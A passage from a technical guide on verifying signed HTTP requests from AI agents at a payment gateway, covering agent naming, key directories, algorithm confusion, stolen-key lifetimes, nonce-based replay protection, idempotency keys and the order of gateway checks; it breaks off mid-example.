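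**The Agent Name Service (ANS)** stays closest to ordinary certificates. In the design by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, an agent sends its details to a registration authority, which checks them and asks a certificate authority for an X.509 certificate. The names describe what the agent does:

```
a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa
```

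The name contains the protocol, the agent, its capability, provider and version, and an extra label. Upgrading the agent to version 2.2 therefore changes the name and would require a new certificate.

The pseudo-code in the ANS paper isn't suitable for copying directly. Its certificate check follows the chain and looks for revocation, but never checks the certificate's validity dates. Its signature check decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the result with a hash of the data. That roughly describes an older form of RSA, but not Ed25519 or ECDSA, which don't encrypt anything.

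An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number s. The gateway computes a hash h from R, the public key A and the message, and then tests whether

```
s·B = R + h·A
```

where B is a fixed point that everyone knows. The two sides are equal if the holder of the private key signed this message. At no stage does the gateway recover a hash from the signature. ECDSA uses a different equation but also gives only a yes or no. In practice a programmer should call a library's verification function and never write this step by hand.

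### Algorithm confusion

Because algorithms work so differently, the gateway must know which one to run. It's dangerous to let the request decide. Suppose a gateway supports both Ed25519 and the shared-secret algorithm HMAC, and chooses between them by reading the `alg` label in the request. An attacker can then do the following:

1. Copy the accounts agent's public key from its certificate.
2. Write a false payment and compute an HMAC over its signature base, using the bytes of the public key as the shared secret.
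3. Label the result `alg="hmac-sha256"` and send it with the agent's certificate.

The gateway looks up the agent's key, reads the algorithm label and runs the HMAC check with the same bytes the attacker used. The results match, so the gateway accepts a payment that nobody signed with the private key. Including the label in the signature base doesn't prevent this, because the attacker computes the HMAC over the whole base.

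The remedy is to record the algorithm with the key and ignore any other choice. In a workload identity token, the `alg` inside `cnf` names the algorithm that the agent's signature must use. The issuer has signed this value, so the attacker can't change it. Campbell and colleagues also rule out shared-secret algorithms and the value `none`, which means no signature. Meunier and Major likewise ban HMAC from Web Bot Auth. When the gateway checks the issuer's signature, it should also accept only algorithms that it has configured for that trust domain.

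### Key directories instead of certificates

Web Bot Auth needs no certificate for the agent. The agent's operator publishes a list of public keys, called a key directory, at a fixed path on its website. Each request names the site in a header called Signature-Agent, which the signature must cover:

```
Signature-Agent: pay="https://buyer.example"
```

The gateway fetches the directory, finds the key with the matching `keyid` and verifies the request. The web address that served the keys then becomes the agent's identifier, which the gateway can log, limit or block. Until then, the address is only the sender's claim, and Meunier and Major forbid basing any policy on it.

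The gateway still relies on a certificate, but indirectly. It fetches the directory over TLS and uses the website's TLS certificate to confirm that it has reached buyer.example. This lets an agent approach thousands of sites that have no record of it, without getting each one to trust a special issuer. But nobody has checked who is behind the address, so an attacker could register buyer-accounts.example, publish a key there and sign valid requests. A payment service would therefore need its own list of approved addresses.

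The gateway is also fetching a page at the request of an unknown sender, who could direct it to a machine inside the gateway's network or to a very large file. Meunier and Major recommend refusing private network addresses and limiting the size and duration of each fetch.

To save time, the gateway keeps copies of the keys it has fetched. It needs to look up each key by both its `keyid` and the address it came from. The `keyid` is a hash of the key, so it is practically unique, but it doesn't identify the address. Suppose an attacker sends a request from mallory.example under that address, and the gateway stores the attacker's key. The attacker then signs a payment request with the same key and puts `https://buyer.example` in the Signature-Agent header. If the gateway looks up keys by `keyid` alone, it finds the attacker's key, the signature verifies, and the log records a payment request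 from buyer.example.

The real buyer.example can't detect or stop this, because the gateway never fetches its directory. If the gateway instead looks up the address and key as a pair, it finds no entry for buyer.example with this key. It may then fetch buyer.example's directory, which doesn't list the key. Either way, it can't attribute the request to that address.

An operator should replace keys regularly, but the identifier must stay the same. In Web Bot Auth, the operator adds the new key to the directory before using it and removes the old key once it expires. The directory's address doesn't change, so the gateway still recognises the agent. If gateways keep a copy of the directory for 24 hours, the operator should publish the new key at least a day before using it, because a gateway doesn't have to fetch the directory again when it receives an unknown key.

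If the gateway knows a key but can't link it to an address, it can identify the agent only by the key's hash, so an agent with a new key looks like a new agent. A certificate avoids this because its subject field names the agent. When the agent changes keys, the issuer signs a new certificate with the same name and the new key, and the gateway accepts it without any change to its settings. Issuers replace their own keys too, so a gateway may hold several keys for one issuer and use a label such as `June 5` to choose between them.

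### How long a stolen key keeps working

Suppose a thief copies the accounts agent's private key at 12:00 on 6 December. The operator notices at 14:00 and reacts at once. How long the key keeps working depends on how the gateway finds out:

| Arrangement | Stolen key works until | Time after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token issued at 11:30, with a new key for each token | 12:30 the same day | 30 minutes |
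| Live query to the issuer for every request | Shortly after 14:00 | About 2 hours |
| Revocation list that the gateway downloads daily at 13:30 | 13:30 the next day | 25.5 hours |
| Key directory with a 24-hour cache, last fetched at 13:30 | 13:30 the next day | 25.5 hours |
| One-year certificate with no revocation check | The certificate's expiry | Up to a year |

The 24-hour cache comes from Meunier and Major's sample directory, which sets a cache lifetime of 86,400 seconds. In the example, the operator removes the key half an hour after the gateway fetched the directory, so the gateway keeps accepting the key for another 23.5 hours. In the worst case, the gateway fetches the directory just before the removal, and the thief has the full 24 hours. Meunier and Major say that removing a key does not revoke it and that the agent has no way to notify gateways before their cached copies expire.

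An outage at the directory can keep a removed key in use beyond the 24 hours. The gateway must not discard its stored keys just because a refresh gets no answer, since a brief failure at buyer.example would then disable its agents everywhere. If the gateway reaches the directory and the key is missing, it must stop accepting the key.

Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a signed request, but a thief who has the private key can still sign new requests with new timestamps.

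A revocation list is a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that an issuer has withdrawn. If the gateway downloads it as rarely as it would a directory, it learns of withdrawals about as late. A live query, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), is faster. But if the issuer's server doesn't respond, the gateway must choose between refusing genuine agents and accepting keys that may be stolen. Huang and colleagues use both methods in ANS but don't specify how recent the revocation information must be.

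Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security alerts, which would notify them of a stolen key. A service that receives such an alert must stop using the affected credentials. This could be quick, but only among organisations that have agreed to exchange alerts.

A short-lived token expires even if nobody notices the theft. If the operator in the example had taken a week to discover it, the directory key would have worked for that week and up to a day longer, but the token would still have expired at 12:30. Campbell and colleagues recommend lifetimes measured in hours and a new key for each token. If the key stayed the same, a thief who had the private key could copy the agent's next token from a request and keep signing requests as the agent. Even with new keys, a thief who still controls the agent's machine may be able to obtain new tokens in the agent's name.

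For an agent that makes payments, a one-hour token is the better choice if the issuer is reliable. The agent has to keep renewing the token, and payments stop if the issuer is down for more than an hour. A thief can do less damage with the key of a crawler that reads public pages, so a 24-hour directory cache may be good enough for the crawler.

### Tracking and gatekeeping

Giving every agent a name that any website can verify creates a privacy risk for the people who use agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could use agents' identifiers to connect one person's activities across many sites. Web tracking already does this, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a list of visited websites, because they may include the person's aims and limits. Flanagan's example is someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight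 that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

Meunier and Major reply that a key should represent a company, a role or a piece of software, not a person. They also advise operators to change keys and to avoid signing information that would link a person's activities. They write that anonymous agents should use a different protocol.

The advice to use a shared identity is sound, because if a million people use an assistant that signs as one company, the signature identifies the company, not the person. Changing keys does little to hide an agent, because its web address stays the same. Meunier and Major designed it that way so that sites could recognise a returning agent. Someone who runs a personal agent from their own domain would therefore be recognisable everywhere. Carleton's opaque identifiers hide a name, but services that see the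 same stable identifier can still match it.

Some designs for agents make tracking easier than necessary. In Syros and colleagues' SAGA, an agent's identifier contains its user's email address, as in `alice@company.com:calendar_agent`. Sigilum requires a header with a stable identifier for the user or service account behind each request. Revocation checks can also leak information, because a live query shows the issuer which service an agent is visiting, and fetching a directory shows its host which gateways are checking keys.

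The gatekeeping objection is that a site that can recognise agents can also shut them out. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some companies' business. Such companies might admit only agents from a few large operators, or refuse all unsigned requests. That would hurt small developers and people who run their own software.

Meunier and Major answer that signing is voluntary and that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Their protocol requires no prior agreement between agent and site, so a small developer can publish a key as easily as a large company. They still leave each site to decide whom to admit, and say that their document gives no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

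This answers the charge that the protocol itself excludes anyone, but sites could still use the protocol to exclude people. A rule such as "only these five operators" is hard to enforce today because User-Agent lines are easy to fake. Signatures would make such a rule easy to enforce reliably. The objection has little force for the accounts agent, because a payment service has to know whose money it is moving. It is much stronger for an agent that reads public pages for a private person, because the site may not need to know who is asking.

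## Timestamps, nonces and protection against replay

Replay means sending a validly signed request again, either unchanged or with changes only to parts the signature doesn't cover. Suppose someone copies the accounts agent's signed request to pay Lindgren Paper and sends it to the gateway a second time. The certificate is genuine, the body matches its digest and the signature verifies, because the agent did sign these bytes. If the gateway checks nothing else, the supplier receives another 480 euros.

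A signature lets the gateway detect forged requests and changes to the parts it covers, but not replay, because a replayed request is identical to the original. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), which describes a prototype gateway for agents, makes the same distinction. The gateway can verify a proof without remembering earlier requests, but to resist replay it must keep a record and update it with each request.

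If the connection drops before the gateway answers a payment request, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. It may send the same bytes again, but the gateway can't distinguish this retry from an attacker's replay. The agent should therefore sign the retry with a new timestamp and nonce. The new signature shows that someone with the key meant to send the request again, but it doesn't prevent a second payment.

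To replay a request, an attacker first has to capture it. TLS prevents that on the network, but a proxy that decrypts the traffic can still copy the request, and so can anyone who reads proxy logs that contain complete headers.

### What a timestamp leaves open

The agent signed the payment request at 10:00:00, with an expiry time of 10:01:00. A thief who copies the request from a proxy at 10:00:01 has 59 seconds to resend it. At 20 copies a second, a simple script could send 1,180 copies, worth 566,400 euros in total, and all of them would pass the timestamp check.

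A shorter lifetime reduces the damage but doesn't prevent replay. With an expiry of 5 seconds, the same thief could still send 80 copies, worth 38,400 euros. The gateway would also refuse legitimate requests delayed by a slow network. To limit each request to one use, the gateway has to store the nonces it has accepted.

### The acceptance rule

The gateway needs two settings, a maximum age *w* and a clock tolerance *s*. It accepts a request only if all of these conditions hold:

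```
now - w  <=  created  <=  now + s
now      <=  expires
the replay cache does not contain this key and nonce
```

The first line defines the acceptance window, the span of creation times that the gateway accepts at a given moment. If *w* is 60 seconds and *s* is 5, then at 10:00:30 the window runs from 09:59:30 to 10:00:35.

The tolerance is for agents whose clocks are ahead of the gateway's. A clock that is behind needs no separate allowance, because it only makes requests look older than they are. If the agent's clock is 20 seconds behind, its requests have 40 seconds to arrive instead of 60. If it is 70 seconds behind, the gateway refuses everything the agent sends.

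The upper limit on the creation time also keeps the cache finite. Without it, an agent could date a request a year ahead, and the gateway would have to store the nonce for more than a year.

The gateway chooses *w*, and the agent chooses the expiry time. Backman and colleagues describe the expiry as a hint from the signer and let the verifier reject a signature earlier. If an agent sets `expires` to tomorrow, the gateway still accepts the signature for only 60 seconds.

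### How long to keep a nonce

If the gateway accepts a request that arrives at time *a*, the request's creation time is at most *a + s*. The gateway will refuse any copy after `created + w`, which is at most *a + s + w*. It may therefore need to keep the nonce for up to *w + s* after the request arrives, or 65 seconds with these settings.

At 2,000 requests a second, the cache holds at most 2,000 × 65 = 130,000 entries. If each entry takes 100 bytes, that is 13 megabytes. With a maximum age of 24 hours, the same traffic would need about 173 million entries and 17 gigabytes.

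These figures are upper limits. If a request arrives immediately from an agent with an accurate clock, the gateway can delete its nonce after 60 seconds. The gateway can store a deletion time with each nonce, set just after the earlier of `created + w` and the expiry.

It's easy to forget the allowance for future timestamps when deciding how long to keep nonces. ApertoID, the simpler signing scheme for agents, accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds old or 300 seconds ahead, so a copy can remain valid for up to 600 seconds after the original arrives. Ferro's verification procedure correctly keeps the nonce until 300 seconds after the signed time. But the text also says the cache need only keep entries for the duration of the window, which a programmer could read as 300 seconds from arrival. An attacker could then replay a request dated 200 seconds ahead between 300 and 500 seconds after it first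 arrived.

Keeping each nonce for exactly *w + s* can still leave a gap. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a preview package for securing agents' messages to tool servers, uses a shared-secret HMAC but has the same replay problem. Its tests allow a timestamp difference of 60 seconds in either direction and keep each nonce for 120 seconds, which matches *w + s*. The code deletes the nonce when exactly 120 seconds have passed, while it still accepts a message dated 60 seconds ahead of its first arrival. Keeping the nonce for one more second would close the gap. The package also lets programmers set any nonce lifetime above zero, even one much shorter than the acceptance window.

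### How long a nonce has to be

Agents choose nonces at random, so two legitimate requests can carry the same one by chance. The gateway then refuses the second as a replay, which blocks a genuine payment but doesn't help an attacker.

With *n* nonces in the cache there are about *n*²/2 pairs. If each nonce has *b* random bits, any given pair matches with probability 1/2^b. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore about

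```
n^2 / 2^(b+1)
```

When the result is far below 1, it is also approximately the chance of any collision at all. For 130,000 nonces it gives:

| Random bits | Expected matching pairs | Chance of at least one | Gateway refuses an honest request about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.0 | 86% | 17 seconds |
| 48 | 0.00003 | 0.003% | 12.5 days |
| 64 | 0.0000000005 | 0.00000005% | 2,200 years |

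The last column comes from the chance that a new request matches one of the stored nonces, *n*/2^b, multiplied by 2,000 requests a second.

ApertoID allows nonces as short as 32 bits, which is too short for a gateway this busy. WIMSE requires at least 64 bits and recommends 96, so that several machines can sign for one service without coordinating their nonces.

The gateway should store each nonce together with the agent's key, so that only nonces from the same agent can collide. If 2,000 agents each sent one request a second with 32-bit nonces, the gateway would refuse an honest request about every 9 hours, compared with every 17 seconds if it stored the nonces alone.

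Storing the key with the nonce also prevents one agent from blocking another's requests. Ferro's procedure looks up the nonce alone, so a dishonest agent that saw another agent's request in transit could send its own request with the same nonce first, and the gateway would refuse the other agent's request. For a similar reason, a gateway should keep nonces with different purposes apart. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), a security evaluation of agents that delegate tasks to one another, includes a test that nonces for requests and nonces for authorizations are recorded separately.

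### How a replay cache fails

If a gateway looks up the nonce, verifies the signature and only then stores the nonce, two copies of a request that arrive a few milliseconds apart can both pass the lookup before the nonce is stored. Ferro's procedure has this weakness as written, and its DNS query between the lookup and the insertion can make the gap longer. Ferro delays the insertion for a good reason, to stop people without a valid key from filling the cache.

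The remedy is for the gateway to use a single operation that stores the nonce only if it is absent, and to refuse the request if that operation fails. Databases offer such operations, which add little overhead to an ordinary write. Microsoft's package uses a lock so that only one request at a time can check for a nonce and store it.

If four gateways share the traffic and each keeps its own record, a thief can replay a 480-euro payment until each gateway has accepted it once, and the supplier receives 1,920 euros. A shared database prevents this, but every request has to wait for the database, and an outage there affects all four gateways.

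Alternatively, a load balancer can send all requests with the same key and nonce to the same gateway. That avoids the shared database, but if a gateway fails, its replacement doesn't have its records.

Replay protection is much simpler on a single server. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) tests a group of clinical AI agents that communicate through one relay, and adds a 30-second window and a nonce record to that relay. The whole change, including new authentication and access rules, took about 80 lines of Python.

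Microsoft's package keeps its nonces in memory by default, so restarting the program erases them. Anyone with a copy of a recent request can then replay it once. To prevent this, the gateway could store the nonces on disk, which makes each request slower, or refuse all requests for *w + s* after the restart.

Any request that the gateway accepted before restarting at time *R* had a creation time of at most *R + s*, so the gateway can refuse every request created at or before *R + s* and accept later ones as usual. Agents with accurate clocks are then shut out for about 5 seconds instead of 65. With ApertoID's tolerance of 300 seconds, the same method would shut them out for 5 minutes.

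**Eviction under load.** Many caches delete old entries when they run out of memory. An attacker with a valid key of their own can send a flood of correctly signed requests until the cache drops the nonce of a copied payment request. Ferro's rule that only verified requests enter the cache doesn't stop this, because the attacker's requests pass verification.

When the cache is full, a payment gateway should refuse new requests rather than delete a nonce whose request could still be replayed. It can limit each agent's entries so that one agent can't fill the cache and block the others. A gateway that can't reach its cache faces the same choice between refusing requests and risking a replay. Meunier and Major warn that it shouldn't then treat a valid signature as evidence against replay. It might still serve public pages, but it should hold back payments.

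The gateway deletes nonces according to its own clock. If an attacker can set that clock back, perhaps by faking the network time service, the gateway will accept an expired request whose nonce it has already deleted. Ferro recommends taking the time from an authenticated source.

### Replay failures in x402 payments

Two groups of researchers measured these failures in x402, a payment protocol for agents that Coinbase released in May 2025. When an agent asks for paid content, the server replies with the HTTP status "402 Payment Required" and a price. The agent signs a payment authorization and resends the request with the authorization in a header. A service called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain.

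In the standard scheme, the authorization contains a nonce, and the blockchain rejects any attempt to use it twice. But a server that delivers content before settlement and keeps no record of used nonces can deliver the content again for each copy of the header it receives.

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) first tested replay on their own server. When they sent one payment 5, 10 or 50 times, the server made 5, 10 or 50 deliveries. The duplicates stopped when the server recorded each payment's identifier. They then sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live server on a test network. In the worst round, that server delivered the content 248 times.

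In an audit of three software kits for x402, all three checked timestamps but none recorded payment identifiers. One still avoided duplicates in a mode that settled the payment before responding.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Coinbase's production facilitator through their own shop. They sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds, and in 6% of the rounds the shop delivered twice for one payment. Such failures are hard to notice afterwards because the blockchain shows a single, correct payment.

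A version of x402 for variable prices did worse because its authorization sets a spending limit but has no nonce for each call. With a limit of $1.00 and a price of $0.01 per call, someone who had copied the authorization could make up to 99 unauthorized calls. The attack worked in all 10 trials.

The seller loses money in these attacks, whereas the buyer loses money when an invoice payment is replayed, but the remedy is similar. Ling and colleagues propose that the facilitator mark a nonce as pending in one indivisible step, refuse any other request that carries it, and mark it as used after settlement. In their test system, checking the nonce added about 12 milliseconds to each request, while the AI model's work took 1,000 milliseconds on average.

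Li and colleagues prove that if a server claims each payment in one indivisible step before delivering, the payment can't be replayed while the server remembers the claim. Their theorem assumes that the server accepts timestamps up to *W* seconds before or after its own clock time and remembers claims for longer than *W*. To prevent replay even after it forgets a claim, the server needs to remember each claim for more than 2*W*. If *W* is 60 seconds and the server forgets claims after 90, a payment dated 60 seconds ahead works again between 90 and 120 seconds after its first use.

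The server also has to record a value that stays the same when a request is replayed. Li and colleagues point out that if it stores the raw bytes of the payment header, it will treat the same payment as new when the JSON fields are reordered. A gateway for signed HTTP requests could have a similar flaw if it recorded signatures instead of nonces, because with ECDSA anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid signature on the same message without the private key.

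### Nonces chosen by the gateway, and counters

The gateway can also choose the nonce itself, using the Accept-Signature header from RFC 9421:

1. The agent asks to make a payment.
2. The gateway refuses for now and replies with a fresh nonce.
3. The agent signs the payment with this nonce.
4. The gateway checks that it issued the nonce, deletes it in the same step and continues with the request.

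The reply in step 2 would contain a header such as this:

```
Accept-Signature: pay=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
  "content-type" "content-digest");created;expires
  ;nonce="GATEWAY-NONCE"
```

When the gateway issues the nonces, replay protection doesn't depend on the agent's clock, and a restart does less harm. If the gateway loses its record of those nonces, it rejects legitimate requests but doesn't accept replayed ones.

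Having the gateway issue the nonces also stops an attack that ordinary nonces don't. Someone with access to the agent's signing service for one minute could sign a hundred payments dated at intervals over the next hour and send each one when its time came. With ordinary nonces, each would be new, so the gateway would accept the payments while the certificate remained valid. If the nonces came from the gateway, the attacker couldn't prepare signatures for nonces that didn't exist yet.

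Issuing nonces requires the gateway to exchange extra messages with the agent before each payment. The gateway can avoid some of this delay by including the next nonce in each response, but an agent that sends many requests at once needs several nonces. The gateway must also limit how many it issues, or strangers could fill its memory by requesting nonces they never use. Meunier and Major allow a website to request a nonce this way, and suggest that it return status 429, "Too Many Requests", when it sees a signature or nonce more often than its policy permits.

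Counters need the least memory. The agent numbers its requests, and the gateway stores only the highest number it has accepted for each key. It refuses any request whose number isn't higher. This works well if one program sends requests one at a time. But if request 42 arrives before request 41, the gateway refuses 41 even though it isn't a replay.

Copies of an agent that share a key also have to coordinate which copy uses which number. Blockchain accounts use counters of this kind, also called nonces. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that conflicts can arise when an agent, its operator and other software all send transactions from one account, and that attackers can make these conflicts worse. It recommends having a single component assign the numbers. Random nonces are usually simpler for a busy agent running on several machines.

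### Retries and idempotency keys

When the agent signs a retry with a new nonce, the gateway accepts it. If the first payment had succeeded, the supplier would be paid twice. To prevent this, the agent chooses one identifier for the payment, called an idempotency key, and sends it with every attempt. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without moving any money.

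The service must store the identifier in one indivisible step before it pays, for the same reason as with nonces. It should keep the identifier longer than the agent might continue retrying, which could be days. The agent's signature should cover the identifier, as the shopping protocol UCP requires. Otherwise a thief could attach a new identifier to a copied payment request, and only the nonce would stop a second transfer.

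Nonces and idempotency keys handle different situations:

| What arrives | What the replay cache does | What the idempotency key does |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's copy of a payment | The gateway refuses it | The service doesn't pay again |
| The agent's retry with a new signature | The gateway accepts it | The service doesn't pay again |
| A thief's copy of a request to read a supplier's bank details | The gateway refuses it | Nothing useful; the thief can still receive the details |

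An idempotency key doesn't protect a read from replay, because the thief wants the response. A replayed payment can also reveal information, such as the balance left in the account, if the service answers with the stored result.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends writing operations as "set position to X" instead of "increase by X", because repeating them then usually changes nothing. A replay can still do harm if the value has changed in the meantime. If the agent sets a spending limit to 5,000 euros and lowers it to 500 half a minute later, replaying the first request restores the higher limit.

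### What the profiles require

RFC 9421 recommends a creation time but leaves the expiry and nonce to each application. The three schemes for agents and services make different choices:

| Scheme | How long a signature lasts | Nonce | Replay cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth (Meunier and Major) | 24 hours at most, as a recommendation | Optional | Each website decides |
| WIMSE (Salowey and Sheffer) | On the order of minutes | Required, at least 64 bits | Optional, and gateways needn't share it |
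| ApertoID (Ferro) | 300 seconds by default, adjustable from 60 to 600 | Required, 32 to 128 bits | Required, and all instances must share it |

**Web Bot Auth** has the loosest rules on replay. Meunier and Major explain that short signature lifetimes make requests more likely to fail when clocks disagree or signing breaks down, and that rejecting repeated nonces requires an atomic check across every machine that enforces the rule. That is hard for a company that checks signatures in data centres around the world. The check would also bring little benefit for a crawler reading public pages, because an attacker who replays its request gets a page that anyone can read.

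The same rules are much too loose for payments. If a signature covers only the host and lasts 24 hours, a thief can use it for a day. Several sample signatures in the draft are valid for 100 years so that the test data doesn't expire, and Meunier and Major warn against copying that setting.

WIMSE requires a nonce but doesn't require the recipient to store it. Salowey and Sheffer leave caching to local policy and acknowledge that a replay to another machine in the same cluster can succeed. Making the cache optional makes the scheme easier to run on many machines. In their example, a signature is valid for only 300 seconds, which limits the time available for a replay.

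The nonce has a second use in WIMSE that doesn't require a cache. When a service signs its response, it must include the nonce of the request it is answering. Without this, a compromised proxy could keep a signed "payment accepted" response from an earlier invoice, block today's payment and return the old response, which names the same method and path. With it, the agent would detect the replay because the old response contains the wrong nonce.

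ApertoID has the strictest replay protection. Its signature has no expiry field, so the receiving service alone decides how long to accept it, and Ferro chose 300 seconds to allow for inaccurate clocks. The shared nonce cache protects all the machines of one service, but not a different service that accepts the same agent, because that service doesn't have the nonce in its cache and the signature doesn't name its recipient.

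For the accounts agent, the gateway should follow ApertoID's rule on shared caches, require the longer nonces that WIMSE recommends, and set a maximum age of about 60 seconds. It can also apply these rules to Web Bot Auth signatures, since the protocol allows nonces and lets each website set its own limits. Some agents will send valid Web Bot Auth requests without a nonce. The gateway can refuse these and use Accept-Signature to ask for a new signature that includes one.

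## The gateway's checks in order, from arrival to forwarding

A gateway has to check the coverage, certificate, times, body and nonce of every request, and some of these checks work only in the right order. The procedure below extends the verification steps in RFC 9421, which end with the signature itself and leave nonces, permissions and forwarding to each application. For the payment service, the maximum age is 60 seconds and the clock tolerance is 5 seconds.

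```
If any step fails, refuse the request and skip the rest.

 1. PARSE        Read the headers and the raw body.
                 Refuse malformed headers and bodies over 64 KB.
 2. CHOOSE       Find the signatures with tag="agent-payment".
                 There must be exactly one.
 3. COVERAGE     It must cover the method, host, path, query, content
                 type, content digest and any idempotency key.
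                 It must have created, expires and nonce.
 4. CERTIFICATE  Get the sender's certificate. Check the issuer, its
                 right to name this subject, its signature, the
                 dates, revocation and permitted use.
 5. ALGORITHM    Take the algorithm from the certificate.
                 It must be on the gateway's own list.
 6. TIMES        now - 60 <= created <= now + 5  and  now <= expires
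 7. REBUILD      M = signature base of the request as received
 8. VERIFY       HTTP_VERIFY(M, certificate.key, S) must be true
 9. DIGEST       The hash of the raw body must match the digest.
10. NONCE        Store (certificate.key, nonce) only if absent, in one
                 operation. It must have been absent.
11. PERMISSIONS  certificate.subject must be allowed this payment.
12. FORWARD      Remove unsigned headers, sign for the backend, send.
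```

In step 1, the gateway should use a complete parser for structured headers rather than a quick pattern match. Backman and colleagues warn that if a parser doesn't require closing quotes in the list of components, an attacker can insert extra text into the signature base.

The tag in step 2 is a signature parameter that identifies the signature's purpose. The agent adds it alongside the time and nonce. The signature covers the tag, so a proxy can't change it, although it can rename a label. But the tag's value is public, and a stranger can put the same tag on their own signature, so the gateway should use the tag only to decide which signature to check.

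If the request also names an algorithm, Backman and colleagues require verification to fail unless that algorithm matches the one in the certificate.

### Where the order matters

The gateway checks the certificate before the signature because the certificate supplies the key for step 8. Salowey and Sheffer require the same order in WIMSE and forbid further processing until the gateway has fully validated the message. Between steps 4 and 8, the gateway knows that the certificate is genuine but not that the sender holds the key, because anyone can attach a copy of the certificate. It shouldn't count the request against the agent's rate limit yet. Otherwise an attacker could send a thousand requests with the accounts agent's certificate and invalid signatures, and the gateway would turn away the agent's real payment requests.

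The times are also unproven when the gateway tests them in step 6. This is safe because a thief who writes a newer time into an old request passes step 6 but fails step 8. Steps 3 and 6 take little compute, and a gateway that has to fetch certificates over the network can save work by moving step 6 ahead of step 4. *Chasing Signatures*, an account by the ticket marketplace SeatGeek of how it checks requests from ChatGPT agent, recommends quick tests of this kind before any cryptography, such as confirming that an Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long.

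The gateway must not record the nonce until both the signature and the digest have passed. If it recorded nonces in step 2, someone who saw the payment request in transit could send its nonce first with a junk signature. The gateway would refuse that request and then refuse the real payment as a replay. Recording the nonce between steps 8 and 9 would leave a similar gap, because the attacker could send the real headers with a different body. That request would pass step 8, use up the nonce and fail step 9.

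The gateway must still record the nonce before forwarding the request, or two copies that arrive together could both reach the payment service. It can check permissions before or after it records the nonce. Checking them afterwards is useful if a person has to approve large payments, because the gateway then refuses any copy that arrives while that person is deciding.

### One good payment and six bad ones

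Say the genuine payment reaches the gateway at 10:00:02. The agent created the signature at 10:00:00, and its certificate is valid from 09:30 to 10:30.

| Request | What arrives | Step that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Good request | The payment of 480 euros, unchanged | None; the gateway forwards it |
| Altered amount | The same headers, but the body now says 4800.00 | 9, digest |
| Expired certificate | A new payment, signed at 10:45 with the certificate that expired at 10:30 | 4, certificate |
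| Unknown issuer | A payment with a certificate that an attacker issued to themselves in the agent's name | 4, certificate |
| Old timestamp | A copy of the good request at 10:05:00 | 6, times |
| Reused nonce | A copy of the good request at 10:00:20 | 10, nonce |
| Second signature | The good request with a stranger's signature added under the same tag | 2, choose |

If the attacker who alters the amount also replaces the digest, the request fails at step 8 instead of step 9.

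In the last row, the agent's own signature is still valid, so a gateway could reasonably accept the request. Backman and colleagues point out that if one bad signature is enough to reject a message, an attacker can block good messages by adding bad signatures. That risk is small here, because an attacker who can add a signature to the agent's request in transit could also drop the request. If the attacker instead sends a separate copy with the added signature, the gateway refuses it at step 2, before recording the nonce, so the original still goes through.

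Salowey and Sheffer also require a recipient to reject a message with two signatures under the WIMSE tag. This prevents a program that loops over several signatures from mixing their details, which is an easy mistake to make. For example, a supplier with its own certificate could take yesterday's payment request and add a new signature with today's time and a new nonce. If the gateway takes the sender's name from the agent's signature and the time and nonce from the supplier's, it pays yesterday's invoice again. A gateway that accepts several signatures must take the name, coverage, time and nonce from the same one.

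A stranger's signature with a different tag does no harm, because the gateway ignores it.

### Handing the payment to the backend

The signature protects the headers it covers, but the backend may act on others. For example, some web frameworks let an `X-HTTP-Method-Override` header replace the request's method. A proxy could add `X-HTTP-Method-Override: DELETE` to the signed payment request, and the request would still pass the first eleven steps. Backman and colleagues suggest removing sensitive unsigned parts before processing. For a payment service, it's safer to forward only the signed headers and the few that HTTP needs, because a list of dangerous headers is never complete.

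The backend also needs to know who the verified sender is. The gateway can tell it in a new header and sign the request again with its own key:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: pay-3.internal.example
Verified-Agent: "wimse://buyer.example/accounts"
Signature-Input: gw=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
  "content-type" "content-digest" "verified-agent")
  ;created=1796551202;expires=1796551262;nonce="NEW-NONCE"
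  ;keyid="GATEWAY-KEY";tag="from-gateway"
Signature: gw=:GATEWAY-SIGNATURE:
```

The backend needs only one public key, the gateway's, and the new signature covers the internal host name. The agent's signature would fail at the backend because the host has changed. Backman and colleagues give an example of this arrangement in which the proxy's signature also expires after 60 seconds. They advise the proxy to sign the relevant parts of the request again rather than only the agent's signature, because an attacker can sometimes construct a key that makes the same signature valid for a different message.

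The backend then has to trust the gateway about who sent the payment. Salowey and Sheffer note that re-signing authenticates the intermediary instead of the original sender, and leave the matter to local policy. Meunier and Major say that a proxy's report doesn't replace the original signature, and ask proxies not to remove it. For payments, the gateway should at least log the original request and signature, so someone can check later what the agent signed.

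The gateway's checks don't protect the payment service from an attacker who can reach it directly, for example through a forgotten public address or a test server on the same internal network. The attacker would only have to write `Verified-Agent: "wimse://buyer.example/accounts"` into a request to pass as a verified agent. A firewall that admits only the gateway helps, but one wrong setting can open it. If the payment service also requires the gateway's signature, it refuses the attacker's request by any route.

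Meunier and Major warn that a proxy in front of a site could impersonate an agent by replaying the agent's signature to another of the site's proxies. A company with two gateways can prevent this by having them share a replay cache.

**Different readings of the same request.** A signature over the raw body prevents outsiders from adding a second amount, but the agent can still sign a body that contains two. Suppose the accounts agent may pay at most 1,000 euros and someone has taken control of its runtime. The runtime signs this:

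```
{"invoice":"INV-1184","payee":"Lindgren Paper",
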